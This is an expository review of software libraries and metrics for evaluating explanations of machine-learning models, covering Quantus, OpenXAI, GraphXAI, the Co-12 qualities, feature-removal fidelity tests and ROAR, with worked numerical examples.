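# Software libraries for evaluating explanations of machine-learning models: what Quantus, OpenXAI, GraphXAI and others measure and what they leave out

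## Explanations, their types, and the qualities asked of them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain why a model produced a particular output. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the explanation might be that the applicant's low income weighed most in the decision, followed by two missed payments. Large neural networks compute their outputs from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read such a reason directly from those numbers. Researchers have therefore written separate programs, called explanation methods, that take a model and an input and return an explanation. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, counted 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve large computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020.

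*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) points out that two methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Anyone who wants to rely on an explanation therefore needs a way to judge it. Several research groups have published libraries for this purpose, which are reusable software that implements several metrics for scoring explanations, sometimes with datasets and trained models to try them on. Quantus offers more than 35 metrics, mostly for image models. OpenXAI concentrates on tables of data such as credit records, and GraphXAI on models whose input is a network of nodes and links, such as a molecule.

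### Why inspection is not enough

One in three of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed evaluated explanations only by showing a few examples, possibly hand-picked, that looked reasonable. Against this practice, Nauta and colleagues cite work by Julius Adebayo and co-workers on image classifiers. Many methods explain an image classifier by highlighting the pixels that mattered, and the highlights often trace the object's outline, which seems a sensible thing for a model to rely on. But an edge detector, a simple filter with no access to the model, can produce a very similar picture, which a viewer would find just as reassuring.

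An odd-looking explanation is just as hard to interpret. Dembinsky and colleagues use the example of a classifier that labels a photograph as a bird. If the explanation highlights the bird, the model may have recognised the bird and the explanation may be correct, or the model may have relied on something else and the explanation may be wrong as well. If it highlights the background, either the model has wrongly learned to rely on the background and the explanation correctly shows this, or the model is sound and the explanation is wrong. A person who judges by appearances draws the right conclusion in only one of these four situations, where the model and the explanation are both sound.

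A machine-learning model's predictions can be checked against a test set, where each example has a known right answer. Explanations mostly lack such an answer, as Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) observe in *Quantus*, the paper that introduced the library. People can't supply one either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, anyone who understood the model well enough to say how it reasoned would not need the explanation. Human annotators can say how a model ought to have decided, but the model may have decided some other way.

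The exception is a ground-truth explanation, which researchers know is correct because they built the data or the model to make it so. OpenXAI and GraphXAI both include such data. Elsewhere the difficulty remains, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open validation problem for language models, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

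### Types of explanation

The most common type of explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its influence on the prediction. For the refused loan, the numbers might be −0.4 for income, −0.2 for missed payments and +0.1 for years in the same job. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, compute these numbers by perturbation, which means changing the input many times and measuring how the output changes. Other methods use the model's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes.

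A heatmap is a two-dimensional feature attribution, with one number per pixel shown as a colour. A localisation reduces those numbers to yes or no, marking a region such as a box around a bird. Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023) point this out in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* when they classify the libraries' metrics. A library that lists attributions, heatmaps and localisations separately therefore covers fewer distinct types of explanation than its list suggests.

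Subgraph explanations apply the same idea to networks. A graph neural network takes nodes and links as input. If it predicts that a molecule contains a benzene ring, the explanation marks the ring's atoms and bonds. A knowledge graph stores facts as subject, relation and object, and models use it to predict missing facts. The explanation for such a prediction is a set of stored facts. For example, the prediction "Anna, lives in, Paris" might rest on "Anna, works for, the Louvre" and "the Louvre, located in, Paris".

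Other explanations consist of cases. A prototype is a representative example, as when the model calls a bird a sparrow because it resembles three typical sparrows. An influential training example is a training record that strongly pushed the model towards its output, such as a mislabelled photograph. A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have altered the result. For instance, the bank might tell the applicant that another 5,000 a year in income would have secured the loan.

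Surveys classify these types of explanation differently. Nauta and colleagues count influential training examples as prototypes and give counterfactuals no category of their own, reasoning that a counterfactual answers a different question but still takes the form of one of the other types. Dembinsky and colleagues group counterfactuals and prototypes together as example explanations. Comparisons of counts from different surveys have to account for these differences.

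Decision rules and decision trees imitate the model in a form simple enough to read, such as "refuse if income is below 20,000 and the applicant has missed more than one payment". It is easy to measure how well they imitate the model by counting how often both give the same answer. Natural-language explanations are much harder to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* stresses that they may be fluent and persuasive and still miss what drove the output.

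A metric written for one type of explanation rarely fits all the others. Removing the top-ranked pixels is a reasonable test of a heatmap, but it makes no sense when the explanation is a training example. Quantus' *User guidelines* warn that an explanation by example needs a different evaluation from an attribution.

### Twelve qualities and three vocabularies

Nauta and colleagues condensed the literature's various accounts of what makes a good explanation into twelve qualities, which they call Co-12 because each name begins with "Co". The first six concern the content of the explanation, the next three its presentation, and the last three the person who receives it.

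- Correctness: the explanation is true to the model.
- Completeness: it covers all of the model's behaviour that needs explaining.
- Consistency: identical inputs receive identical explanations.
- Continuity: similar inputs receive similar explanations.
- Contrastivity: it helps to answer why the model gave this output and not another.
- Covariate complexity: the features it mentions, and the way they combine, mean something to a person.
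- Compactness: it is short.
- Composition: its format and organisation make it clear.
- Confidence: it states how certain the model's output, or the explanation itself, is.
- Context: it suits the needs and expertise of the user.
- Coherence: it agrees with what people already know and believe.
- Controllability: the user can interact with it or influence it.

Correctness in this list means that an explanation accurately describes the model, even where the model is wrong about the world. If a model rejects loan applications for an absurd reason, a correct explanation gives that reason.

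Quantus sorts its metrics into six categories of its own, and *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) uses three. Much of the apparent disagreement is a difference in terminology.

| What the tests look at | Co-12 | Quantus | OpenXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: match with what the model does | Correctness, completeness | Faithfulness | Faithfulness |
| Robustness: little change when the input changes slightly | Continuity | Robustness | Stability |
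| Plausibility: match with human knowledge | Coherence | Localisation | None |
| Brevity | Compactness | Complexity | None |
| Reaction to a scrambled model or a different class | Correctness, contrastivity | Randomisation | None |
| Obedience to a stated mathematical rule | No single equivalent | Axiomatic | None |
| Equal quality for different groups of people | None | None | Fairness |

Faithfulness, correctness and fidelity are thus three names for the same quality. Dembinsky and colleagues also count completeness as part of it, since omitting an important feature misdescribes the model much as inventing one does. They also note that three of Quantus's categories (localisation, randomisation and axiomatic) group conceptually similar metrics and do not name a quality. Le and colleagues split the randomisation tests by the quality they measure. One test scrambles the model's parameters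 and checks that the explanation changes, which bears on correctness. Another compares the explanations for two different classes, which bears on contrastivity.

Localisation is in the plausibility row because its metrics check whether an explanation concentrates on a region that people expect to matter, such as the box around the bird. If the model ignores the bird, a truthful explanation fails the test, a limitation acknowledged in Quantus' guidelines. OpenXAI measures fairness as the difference in average fidelity or robustness between a majority group and a minority group.

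The same term can also have different meanings. Quantus's Completeness metric checks that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image. This arithmetical condition is much narrower than completeness in Co-12. Quantus's Consistency metric measures how often inputs with the same explanation also receive the same predicted label, whereas consistency in Co-12 concerns whether the same input receives the same explanation. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series that chose its tests from Co-12, measured coherence by the agreement between different explanation methods, although methods can agree with each other without agreeing with people. Both vocabularies have spread nonetheless. The review *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), for example, adopted Quantus's six categories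 for models that combine several kinds of data.

A harder dispute is whether some of these qualities are evidence for others. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many researchers treat robustness as a sign of fidelity. These researchers assume, without saying so, that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs must be reasoning similarly, so an explanation that changes between those inputs must be wrong for at least one of them. Quantus's guidelines object that people decide which inputs look similar, and the model may represent those inputs quite differently. Robustness also doesn't guarantee fidelity, since a method that names income as the decisive feature for every applicant is perfectly robust but may have nothing to do with the model.

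Consistency between models raises a similar problem. According to some of the literature behind Co-12, two models with identical outputs should receive identical explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this because two models can reach the same prediction in different ways, and accurate explanations of them would then have to differ. Their argument seems right when the purpose is to describe a model's inner workings, but it is weaker for methods meant to describe only how outputs depend on inputs.

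### Plausible, faithful, useful

Plausibility is how well an explanation matches human knowledge. Usefulness is how much it helps a person do a task, such as predicting the model's output or catching its errors. A plausible explanation is not necessarily useful.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The explanation might point to earlier convictions when the model relied on the defendant's postcode. A judge who finds this explanation plausible and takes it for the model's reasoning is worse off than with no explanation, because it hides the use of the postcode, which would have led the judge to discount the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible explanation without fidelity may be the worst case.

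They also invented a system for the opposite case, in which an explanation is useful without being plausible. The system explains a text classifier's answers by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A highlighted comma is a very implausible explanation, but users soon distrust the answers that come with commas, and their decisions improve. The explanations of wrong answers also have no fidelity, since the highlighted marks played no special part in the classifier's decision.

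So a good result in a study with users does not establish fidelity. Fidelity does not guarantee usefulness either, because a perfectly faithful attribution over 500 features may help nobody. Context is the Co-12 quality closest to usefulness. Nauta and colleagues summarize it as how much the explanation matters in practice.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do, and later surveys have largely kept this scheme.

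At the most demanding level, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded, experts carry out the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of a model and its explanations, and the researcher measures whether the diagnoses improve. Doshi-Velez and Kim want a tough baseline for this comparison, which is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. Such studies are slow and specific to one application, and they are rare in language research, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021).

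Human-grounded evaluation replaces the experts with lay people and the real task with a simpler one. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, which measures little beyond plausibility. In forward simulation, which measures simulatability, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they say what change to the input would produce a different output. Both simulation tasks have right answers, so they can show whether participants learned anything from an explanation.

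The third level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. It uses a formula as a proxy for the quality of interest, such as the number of features in the explanation or the drop in the model's output when the top-ranked features are removed. Nauta and colleagues list its advantages as low cost, speed and easy comparison between methods. They also report complaints that user studies are hard to replicate and favour simple explanations that match what people already expect. That last complaint applies mainly to studies that ask for opinions, because someone who has to predict the model's output gains nothing from an explanation that is merely pleasing.

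Doshi-Velez and Kim considered the third level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or explanation being evaluated. To find out which formulas predict success in practice, they proposed a large table of real tasks against explanation methods, with users' measured performance in each cell. They conceded that it would be expensive, since every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

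The libraries work almost entirely at the third level. A typical metric takes a model, some data and a set of explanations and returns a number. Le and colleagues found no metric for context, controllability or confidence in any of the 17 toolkits they examined, and suggested that user studies would be better suited to those qualities.

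## Surveys that count what the libraries contain

The most detailed inventory of the libraries is still the one Le and colleagues presented at the IJCAI conference in 2023. They searched GitHub on 1 December 2022 and found 48 repositories, then added results from two general web searches and the programme of the NeurIPS 2022 conference. They dropped repositories that had neither a paper nor adequate instructions, and any software without at least one metric for explanations. That left 17 libraries. Twelve of them, including Quantus, OpenXAI and GraphXAI, exist only to evaluate explanations. The other five, such as Captum and AIX 360, mainly generate explanations and include a few metrics.

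Two annotators classified every metric by type of data, type of explanation and Co-12 quality, and called in a third person if they could not agree. They arrived at 86 metrics.

### What the 17 libraries contained

Most of the metrics are for feature attributions. Of the 86, 52 accept heatmaps and 51 accept feature importance, which Le and colleagues define as a plain list of scores. Only seven accept localisations, two prototypes, and two decision trees or rules. These figures add up to more than 86 because many metrics accept several types. Thirteen of the 17 libraries handle only feature importance and heatmaps.

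Eleven libraries support images and nine support tables. Only GraphXAI supports graph data, and only Quantus supports time series, though Le and colleagues found no individual metric in Quantus whose documentation explicitly mentioned time series.

Eight libraries test a single Co-12 quality, most often correctness. Quantus covers the most, with six of the twelve. No library has a metric for covariate complexity, composition, confidence, context or controllability. The table shows how the metrics for the other seven qualities are distributed. The first number in each cell is for image data and the second is for tabular data.

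| Quality | Feature importance | Heatmaps | Localisations | Trees and rules | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 16 / 14 | 19 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Completeness | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Consistency | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Continuity | 8 / 7 | 8 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Contrastivity | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
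| Compactness | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Coherence | 3 / 7 | 11 / 6 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Text and networks would add very little. The full grid has six entries for text, three under correctness and three under coherence. It has five for networks, all from GraphXAI and none under correctness.

Le and colleagues also looked for datasets that come with a right answer for the explanation, and found them in five libraries.

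| Library | Data | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ExPMRC | Reading-comprehension questions in English and Chinese, with the supporting evidence marked in the text | About 1,000 questions in each of four sets |
| GraphXAI | Molecules, most of them sorted by whether they contain a certain chemical group | 1,768 to 12,000 molecules in each of four sets |
| GraphXAI | Synthetic networks with varying properties | Four sets, more than 13,000 nodes |
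| BAM | Images that combine objects from one photo collection with scenes from another | 100,000 images |
| XAI-Bench | Synthetic tables drawn from probability distributions | Not stated |
| OpenXAI | A synthetic table with 20 features | 5,000 rows |

ExPMRC differs from the rest because it compares explanations with the sentences that readers marked as supporting an answer. Its metric is named "Correctness", but Le and colleagues classified it under coherence, which seems right because the metric depends on readers' judgments. Only three libraries offered a ready-made way to compare methods on their data. ExPMRC and OpenXAI had public leaderboards, and XAI-Bench had a command that ran six attribution methods on its synthetic tables.

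### How far the totals depend on classification

Six of OpenXAI's metrics measure how closely two sets of feature scores agree, for example on which features rank highest. On synthetic data, one set can be the correct scores built into the data, in which case close agreement is evidence of correctness. The same formulas can also compare two explanation methods, which Nauta and colleagues classify as a test of coherence. Le and colleagues counted all six metrics under both correctness and coherence.

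This choice greatly affects the figures for tables. The grid shows seven coherence metrics for feature importance on tables and six for heatmaps. Without OpenXAI's six, one remains for feature importance and none for heatmaps.

GraphXAI's metrics have the opposite problem. Its faithfulness metric gives the model only the part of the network that the explanation marks and checks whether the output stays the same. Le and colleagues, following Nauta and colleagues, count this as completeness. They count GraphXAI's accuracy metric, which compares the explanation with a known right answer, only as coherence, although they counted the similar comparison in OpenXAI as both coherence and correctness. Their grid therefore shows no correctness metric for networks, even though GraphXAI has a faithfulness metric and planted answers to check explanations against.

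The classification of infidelity is also doubtful, which matters because four libraries implement this metric, more than implement any other. It perturbs the input and compares the change in output that the attribution implies with the actual change. That is a test of fidelity in both name and method, but the inventory lists it under continuity.

Even the number of explanation types depends on how they are classified. Le and colleagues report that the libraries cover five of 13 types. They took their list from Nauta and colleagues, whose 14 categories include "Other" and separate decision trees from decision rules, which Le and colleagues merged. Keeping trees and rules apart and leaving out "Other" gives six of 13. On either count, none of the libraries has a metric for natural-language explanations, plots of how the output varies with one feature, or artificial images that show what a network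 has learned to detect.

### Which quality has the most metrics

For images, correctness is clearly the largest group, with 16 metrics for feature importance, followed by continuity with eight. For tables, the published grid has 14 correctness metrics and seven coherence metrics for feature importance, but it counts OpenXAI's six metrics in both groups. Counting them only as coherence would give eight and seven, while counting them only as correctness would give 14 and one. The second option fits better with how OpenXAI uses them on planted answers, so the counts support the claim that libraries concentrate on fidelity.

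Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, mostly describe the same concentration as Le and colleagues, although their different terms make them seem to disagree. They observe that most toolkits focus on localisation metrics, by which they mean any metrics that score explanations made of image regions rather than words or concepts. These include deletion, which blanks out the highlighted pixels and measures how far the model's confidence falls. In their table, they mark 15 of the 18 rows of localisation metrics as tests of fidelity.

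The one real disagreement remaining is over the Pointing Game, which checks whether the brightest point of a heatmap falls inside the object in the image. Wan and colleagues classify it as a test of fidelity, whereas Le and colleagues classify it as a test of coherence. Coherence is the safer label when a person has drawn the object's outline, because the model may have relied on the background.

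Papers that introduce explanation methods test a different mix of properties than the libraries do. Nauta and colleagues found that quantitative tests in these papers most often measured coherence and output-completeness (how well the explanation accounts for the model's output), followed by correctness. The difference is smaller if output-completeness is counted as part of fidelity, as Dembinsky and colleagues do with completeness, but coherence is still more prominent in the papers than in the libraries. Fidelity suits a library well because a program can test it with only a model and some data.

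### Published metrics that no library implements

The five qualities without a metric might look like qualities that nobody knows how to measure automatically. In fact Nauta and colleagues list published methods for all five. For covariate complexity they cite 24 papers that check whether a feature used in an explanation consistently stands for one concept that people recognise. The remaining four qualities have far less behind them, with two or three papers for each method:

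- Composition: how realistic a generated explanation looks next to real examples.
- Confidence: how accurate the explanation's own statements of uncertainty are.
- Context: how costly it would be for a user to act on a counterfactual, or how well explanations serve a simulated user's task.
- Controllability: how much an explanation improves after a person has given feedback.

Le and colleagues sorted their metrics into the groups that Nauta and colleagues had defined, so the literature and the software can be compared directly. Nauta and colleagues describe 29 kinds of automatic test, of which only 13 appear in the 17 libraries. Seven of the 16 missing tests concern the five qualities that no library covers, but the other nine concern qualities that the libraries do cover. One of the nine counts how often a readable imitation of the model gives the same answer as the model. It appears in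 24 papers, and library developers may have left it out because it takes only one line of code.

Two other missing tests matter for counterfactuals. One measures how much of the input the user would have to change, and the other checks whether the changed input still resembles real data. Someone evaluating the bank's advice to the loan applicant in 2022 would have found neither test in a library.

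In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) reviewed eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025. They found that some metrics are defined but have no usable code, that different papers give the same name to different metrics, and that authors often introduce a metric without saying which quality it is supposed to measure.

### The VXAI review

Dembinsky and colleagues counted metrics in the literature rather than in software. They posted their review, known as VXAI, in 2025 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026. They searched three databases, mainly for earlier surveys, then followed the references back to the papers that first proposed each metric. They kept 362 of 1,459 articles. These contained more than 400 metrics, many of them small variations on one another, and they merged the metrics into 41.

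They classified the 41 metrics by type of explanation, by quality, and by how far the metric interferes with the model or the data. The quality classification has seven categories: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Parsimony corresponds to brevity, coverage means that every input or output receives an explanation, and efficiency is mostly a matter of computing time. The interference classification has five levels and no counterpart in Co-12.

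- Thirteen metrics look only at the explanation and the input, for example at the number of features mentioned.
- Thirteen also observe the model, for example to check that a counterfactual really changes the prediction.
- Seven change the input, as when the evaluator removes the top-ranked features.
- Six change the model, by retraining it or scrambling its parameters.
- Two need a special set-up, such as data with a known right answer or a model simple enough to read.

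The first three levels can score a particular explanation of a model in use, such as one a bank is about to send to an applicant. The last two require a different model or different data from the bank's own, so they test an explanation method in general.

Fidelity is again the most commonly measured property. Eighteen of the 41 metrics address it directly and three more address it in part, while 12 address plausibility, two coverage, two consistency and one efficiency. Classification is also still a problem. The metric with the most sources, 119, compares the explanation with a known answer, and Dembinsky and colleagues count it under both fidelity and plausibility. Some of those known answers come from the way the data was built and others from human annotators, so the 119 sources do not all test the same thing.

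The differences between explanation types are larger. Researchers have used 25 of the 41 metrics on feature attributions, 15 on examples such as prototypes and counterfactuals, 11 on readable models that imitate the original, 6 on explanations in terms of concepts such as "striped", and 2 on natural-language explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues believe that other metrics would transfer, which would raise the figure for natural language from 2 to 17. They found no reports of anyone having tried this, so it is a judgement about what could work.

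Dembinsky and colleagues also exclude some qualities on principle. They leave out fairness because they see it as a property of the model. That is a good reason to leave out studies that use explanations to detect a biased model, but a weaker reason to leave out OpenXAI's fairness metrics, which compare the quality of the explanations that two groups of people receive. They leave out context because, they argue, no automatic proxy can measure how relevant an explanation is to a particular user. Le and colleagues, by contrast, looked for context metrics in the libraries and found none.

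The two totals don't give a reliable ratio of published to available metrics, because the literature search took place two years after the software search and the figure of more than 400 includes minor variants. The comparison with the 29 tests is a better guide, although it covers only papers up to 2020.

### What a count leaves open

An inventory can help a researcher find a suitable library. In December 2022, for example, only one was available for evaluating explanations of graph neural networks. But an inventory does not establish whether a library's metrics measure what they are meant to. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that the number of metrics for a quality is a poor guide to how well it can be measured, since one strong metric may be worth more than several weak ones. Their list has only one metric for efficiency because a clock is enough to measure it.

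A library can have metrics without having ones suited to time series. For *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub again in December 2025 and found six libraries that support time series, where Le and colleagues had found one. Much of this increase comes from looser inclusion rules. Three of the six only generate explanations, and Le and colleagues would have excluded them for having no metrics. The other three are Quantus, XTSC-Bench, which takes all its metrics from Quantus, and time_interpret.

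Together these three libraries offer 52 metrics. Forty-four of them run on time series, but only two were designed specifically for such data. Peter and colleagues point out that some metrics assume that each feature matters independently of the others. In an electrocardiogram, neighbouring moments depend on each other, and so do the signals from different electrodes, but a metric that assumes independence will still return a score.

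The surveys also count implementations with the same name as one method or metric, even if their results differ. Peter and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients, a popular attribution method, through two libraries with matching settings on 443 electrocardiograms. The average correlation between the two versions' rankings of the parts of the signal was −0.14, where 1 would mean the same order. Four other methods gave identical results in both libraries. Le and colleagues obtained very different values for the metric Infidelity from different libraries.

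Counting what a library contains also doesn't show how widely it is used. *XAI-Units* (2025) cites Le and colleagues for the claim that OpenXAI and Quantus are two of the most popular options. Their survey's closest measure of popularity is GitHub stars, which users give to projects as bookmarks. Quantus had 271 stars and OpenXAI had 121, more than any other library devoted to evaluation, so the claim is defensible in that narrow sense. Captum had about 3,600, but *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) reports that it contains only two metrics alongside 22 attribution methods, so most of its users probably use it to generate explanations.

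Le and colleagues also scored each library's usability from 0 to 5 on maintenance, contact with the community and documentation. Quantus scored 5, 4 and 5, OpenXAI 4, 3 and 4, and GraphXAI 4, 2 and 4. The checklist behind the scores includes whether the latest change was less than six months old, whether the developers answer questions, and whether there are tutorials. These are sensible things to check before adopting a library, but they indicate little about how many people have adopted it. A library called Ablation received the same scores as Quantus and had eight stars.

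Published counts go out of date quickly, and later papers keep repeating them. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) still reports that Quantus covers six of 12 qualities, a figure that Le and colleagues worked out for version 0.3.1 in 2022. The category counts for Quantus in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) add up to 27 metrics, whereas Peter and colleagues counted 36.

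To address some of these gaps, Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that anyone who publishes a metric fill in a standard card. The card would list which quality the metric measures, what it assumes, when it is known to fail, how an explanation method could score well without being any better, and the evidence that the metric works. According to the surveys they reviewed, few authors have tested a new metric's sensitivity or stability when proposing it.

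## Fidelity tests that remove features, and why most libraries rely on them

Most fidelity metrics in the libraries are versions of the same test. The evaluator removes the features that an explanation identifies as driving a prediction, then records whether the model's output falls. This requires a model, an input and an explanation, but no known correct explanation to compare against. *DeepFaith* (2025), a paper on producing faithful explanations, therefore describes such tests as a practical alternative to ground truth.

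### Removing features in order

The test has four steps:

1. Rank the input features by the scores that the explanation gives them.
2. Replace the top-ranked feature with a baseline value, such as zero or a black pixel, and run the model on the altered input.
3. Replace the next feature as well, run the model again, and continue down the ranking.
4. Plot the outputs against the number of features removed and summarise the curve, usually by the area under it.

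If the explanation is right, the important features go first, the output falls early and the area is small.

For example, the model f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0x₄ outputs 5.5 at the input (1, 1, 1, 1). Removing a feature, which here means setting it to a baseline of 0, lowers the output by that feature's coefficient. Explanation A gives the correct scores, (3, 2, 0.5, 0). Explanation B gives (2, 3, 0.5, 0), which swaps the scores of the two most important features.

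| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output under A | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Output under B | 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The average output over the four removals is 0.75 under A and 1 under B, so A gets the better score. The curves differ at only one point, because the first two features removed are the same pair under both explanations.

Quantus implements several variants. Pixel Flipping removes single pixels, Region Perturbation removes larger areas, and IROF removes segments of the image. Other researchers call the same procedure deletion, or "most relevant first" (MoRF). The opposite order, "least relevant first" (LeRF), starts with the features that the explanation ranks lowest, so the output should stay high for as long as possible if the explanation is good. Insertion starts with an input of only baseline values and restores the top-ranked features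 one by one.

If insertion and LeRF use the same baseline, they produce the same inputs in reverse order, but the baselines usually differ. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the common convention of using black pixels for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. For text, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two tests that do not use a curve. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept.

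A single ranking of features can't always identify the best set of every size. Møller and colleagues show that the ranking with the best area does so if the best set of n features is always contained in the best set of n + 1. Interactions between features can break this condition. Suppose that a model outputs 3 when it has both x₂ and x₃, 1 when it has x₁ but not both of the others, and 0 otherwise. The best single feature is x₁, but the best pair is x₂ and x₃, so no ranking can produce both.

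### Comparing the size of the scores

The removal curve depends only on the order of the features. An explanation C = (6, 4, 1, 0), which doubles every score in A, produces the same curve as A even though it overstates the effects. Other fidelity metrics use the scores themselves.

Faithfulness correlation repeatedly replaces a random set S of features with the baseline. Each time, it records the sum of the attributions in S and the fall in the output. The score is the correlation between the two, where aᵢ is the attribution of feature i and x_S is the input with the features in S replaced:

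faithfulness correlation = corr over S of ( Σ aᵢ for i in S , f(x) − f(x_S) )

Infidelity measures the error directly. Le and colleagues give the formula, in which I is a random perturbation that the evaluator subtracts from the input, a is the attribution and E denotes the average over perturbations:

infidelity = E [ ( I·a − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

The term I·a multiplies each feature's perturbation by its attribution and adds up the products, which gives the change in output that the attribution implies. In the example, suppose I removes one of the four features at a time, with equal probability. Under A, the implied and actual changes always match, so infidelity is 0. Under B, the implied drop in output from removing x₁ is 2 but the actual drop is 3, a squared error of 1. Removing x₂ also gives a squared error of 1, and the other two removals give 0, so infidelity is 2/4 = 0.5.

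| Score, using single-feature removals | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output during removal (lower is better) | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0 | 0.5 | 3.31 |

All three metrics rank A first, but they differ on whether B or C is worse. C puts the features in the right order but gives them the wrong scores, so it is more useful to someone who only wants to know which feature mattered most. Someone who will read the scores as quantities is better served by B, whose scores are nearly right even though their order is wrong.

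The infidelity formula multiplies the attribution by the size of the perturbation, so it suits scores that measure a feature's effect per unit of change. Scores that measure a feature's total contribution equal these here only because every input is 1.

Such disagreements also occur on real data. Barr et al. (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared metrics for classifiers of tabular data and found that the metrics disagree, which leaves users unsure which explanation to choose.

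### Inputs unlike the training data

In the four-feature example, the formula is known, so its output at (0, 1, 1, 1) is as meaningful as its output anywhere else. A neural network, however, learns its behaviour from examples. If its training photographs contained no black squares, its output for a photograph full of them may have little to do with the pixels they cover. The output may fall because the squares hide important evidence or merely because the input is unlike the training data. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

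Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with an accuracy of 76.68% on the intact images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, but the original network could not use it.

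They also built a small dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the useless features at the top. As they removed the useless features without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so a completely wrong explanation looked informative.

The choice of baseline value affects which explanation method ranks highest. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using baselines such as zero, noise, the average colour and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed markedly from one baseline to another.

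They prove that this can happen even with a linear model. If removal means setting a feature to zero, attributions that account for the feature's value, such as the gradient multiplied by the input, score best. If removal means adding uniform noise, attributions based on the gradient alone score best. In the four-feature model at the input (1, 2, 1, 1), setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by 4 and setting x₁ to zero lowers it by 3, so x₂ matters more. But the same amount of noise changes the output more when added to x₁, which has the larger coefficient. Both results are correct, because the zero baseline measures how much a feature's value contributes to the output, while the noise baseline measures how sensitive the output is to changes in that feature.

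Insertion gave a much more stable ranking across baselines, but this is weak evidence that the ranking is right. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from inputs far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from inputs fairly close to it. Insertion starts from a wholly artificial image, so a method scores well if the first few pixels it selects bring the image back to something the network can handle.

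### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator computes an explanation for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images. If the new network's accuracy on the altered test images is low, the explanation has found pixels that carry information. In the 16-feature test, accuracy under the worst ranking correctly did not fall until ROAR began removing the useful features.

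Basic explanation methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, clearly beat it.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and repeated every training run five times. A more basic problem, which they acknowledge, is that ROAR tests a different model from the one that produced the explanations. Suppose a bank's data contains both monthly and annual income, and its model uses only the monthly figure. An explanation that highlights monthly income is correct, but after that feature is removed, a retrained model can switch to annual income with no loss of accuracy. Hooker and colleagues reply that a sharp drop in accuracy as more features are removed would reveal such redundancy. That would help an evaluator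 notice the duplicate, but it wouldn't show which of the two features the original model used.

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) also found that the shape of the removed area can give away the answer. Suppose a classifier decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A correct explanation marks the object, and removing it leaves a blank patch on that side. The retrained network can use the patch's position to classify the image, so its accuracy stays high and the correct explanation gets a poor score.

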